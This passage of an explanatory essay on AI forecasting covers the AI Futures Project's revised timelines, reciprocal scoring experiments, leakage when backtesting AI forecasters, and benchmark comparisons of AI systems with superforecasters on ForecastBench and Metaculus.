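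Using her average date, 2042, would remove the predictable drift, but a tester would still need to know her full spread of dates at each revision. Augenblick and Rabin show that any path of expected values, however wild, could be likely under some set of beliefs. A ten-year swing that would be enormous for someone whose dates all lie within the next decade would be trivial for someone whose dates run to 2200. The simplest solution is to follow the probability she gives to AI reaching one threshold by one fixed date.

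### How the AI Futures medians moved

After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters moved their median dates later, then moved them earlier during 2026. The forecasts use different thresholds of ability, so the dates in the following table don't form a single series.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Threshold | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
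| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All of them | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved earlier by about a year or more. Comparing his November 2027 forecast with his later forecast of 2027 does not show this change, because the two dates are for different thresholds.

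A consistency check sets a minimum for how far Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts moved. An AI that replaces researchers must be able to write their code, so the Automated Coder cannot arrive after the superhuman AI researcher. If the researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the coder will probably arrive in 2027 or earlier. Lifland's median for the coder must therefore have moved at least two years earlier in three months, and Halstead's at least one year.

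In August, Lifland's spread implied a chance of just under 20% that the coder would arrive by the end of 2027. By November, that chance must have been above 50%. A jump from 20% to 50% is a movement of 0.09 and raises uncertainty by 0.09, so the test gives an excess of 0.18. Any surprise that makes a fairly confident forecaster less certain produces an excess, whether or not she reacts correctly.

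There is a good case that the forecasters were responding to evidence. METR's report differed greatly from what their own model had predicted, so it would have been odd to leave their forecasts almost unchanged. People are also more likely to underreact to strong evidence than to overreact.

On the other hand, moving the forecast later and then earlier is consistent with excess movement. In August Lifland and colleagues had felt "somewhat more confident" in their dates, partly because they had better methods and evidence. They wrote the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. METR's central estimate also had a wide range around it.

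The test cannot decide between these readings. The forecasters work together, share a model and read the same report, so their forecasts over time provide little more evidence than one forecaster's would. On balance, the November revision looks like a reasonable response to surprising news. If the forecasters made a mistake, it was more likely in the earlier model, in which such news was almost impossible. If each forecaster published a probability every quarter for reaching the same threshold by each of the same few dates, outsiders would eventually be able to judge between the readings.

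### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasters take more care when they are rewarded for accuracy, but nobody can pay them now for being right about 2100. Under *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is also the best guess at the other group's median.

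A weakness of this method is that forecasters could also earn the full prize if they all answered zero, or all copied the first number from a web search. Karger and colleagues argue that such shortcuts fail when participants know that some of them will do the work properly. They also propose having forecasters explain their reasoning to teammates, and keeping team membership secret so that friends can't coordinate.

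To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked their online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 vaccinations and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person one of three incentives: a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. The table shows the typical participant's standardised error, where lower is better.

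| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prize drawn by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy on the main measure, but slightly worse across all five percentiles. Both kinds of payment worked better than the lottery. However, the questions were less than four weeks from resolving, and the panel members had proven skill at such questions, while no panel has a similar record on forecasts for 2100.

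Two groups can also agree because they share an error. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths if no new policy were imposed. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

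Karger and colleagues' own mathematics helps to explain how the method can preserve such errors. They assume that a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is then

*f* = (*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. If she thinks the others are unbiased, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. If she thinks they are all too low, she gains by lowering her answer, and a bigger prize pulls her further down. Karger and colleagues reply that a panel of people with strong records gives her little reason to expect a bias.

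Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching superforecasters' answers, can discourage them from reporting their own beliefs about AI. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. If organisers had paid a forecaster who believed the chance was 40% to match the superforecasters, her best answer would also have been 2.3%. AI did win gold by then, so that answer would have given her a Brier score of 0.95, where lower is better, instead of the 0.36 she would have received for her own estimate.

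In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average, they put the difference at only 15%.

Karger and colleagues describe a variant that needs no neutral panel. Organisers identify rival schools of thought, such as four views of China's foreign policy, and ask forecasters to predict what each school will say. A forecaster who could predict what both the people most worried about AI and the sceptics would say would have shown that she understands the argument. This would not show which side is right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about humanity's survival, but acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and may reach only one to five years ahead.

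### Old questions and AI forecasters

A developer could train an AI model only on text written before 2000 and ask it about 2025. This is *backtesting*, which developers already do over shorter periods. It wouldn't work with people, because they can't forget how the last 25 years turned out. Astral Codex Ten describes removing an AI's knowledge of modern events as the dream experiment for long-range forecasting. Researchers could ask such a model Tetlock's questions from 1997, along with thousands of other questions, and have the scores within days.

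The main danger is *leakage*, which means that knowledge from after the cut-off date reaches the forecaster. It can happen in several ways:

- a web page dated 1999 contains a paragraph that somebody added in 2010;
- a scanned book from the 1980s has a modern introduction;
- a search tool ranks old articles by how often later readers linked to them;
- the person who chooses the questions remembers what turned out to matter.

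The last of these problems remains even if the training data is perfectly controlled. A forecaster limited to data from before 1999 who is asked whether Google will be worth more than General Motors in 2024 can infer from the question that Google became a major company. Using questions that people wrote at the time avoids this.

A small leak of answers to a model can look like forecasting skill. Suppose a model has no skill and gives a probability of 50% on every yes-or-no question, for a Brier score of 0.25. If the answers to a fifth of the questions have leaked to it and it gives those with certainty, its score improves to 0.20. A tester could add questions whose answers nobody could have foreseen, such as lottery results. Beating chance on those would reveal a leak, but a model that didn't could still have had access to other answers.

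An early cut-off also leaves the developer with much less digital text to train on, so the model would probably be weaker than today's, and its failures would provide little evidence of what a current model could do. All the questions would come from a single stretch of history, however many there were.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Real history happens only once, but in the game researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like. They can then compare an AI's forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. However, the real world is much harder to forecast than a game.

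### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters at short range. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. A test for a difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

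Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on today's questions and warns that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, though it has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, and these are supposed to require more judgement than questions about data series. Good Judgment points out that one was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer. It also says that nobody has examined whether the top systems make their own forecasts or copy market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. Copying would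 matter a great deal for long-range forecasting, because few questions about 2050 have a useful market price to copy.

Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

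| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead was far from statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.935. This implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

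These contests are also short-range. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May. The accuracy of AI forecasts ten or 25 years ahead remains untested, though AI systems do make them. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander tried a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. It gave a 7% chance on a question about 2040, an answer that cannot be graded yet.

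Researchers could at least apply the other checks to AI forecasting systems on a large scale. They could ask a system thousands of related questions and look for contradictions, then repeat the questions every week and measure how much the forecasts change. They would probably find contradictions, because AI agents still sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident, according to a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Reciprocal scoring looks less promising, because many of the systems rely on the same few language models and could easily make the same errors.

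AI forecasters already seem to share an error with human ones. Astral Codex Ten says the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and by September OpenAI was claiming to have solved one. Some experts think the yearly misses are correlated and amount to one big error that needn't recur. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies, which works well in most fields, works badly for AI.

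Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking what would happen *if* progress were fast may not help either. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a benchmark to measure how much they have improved.
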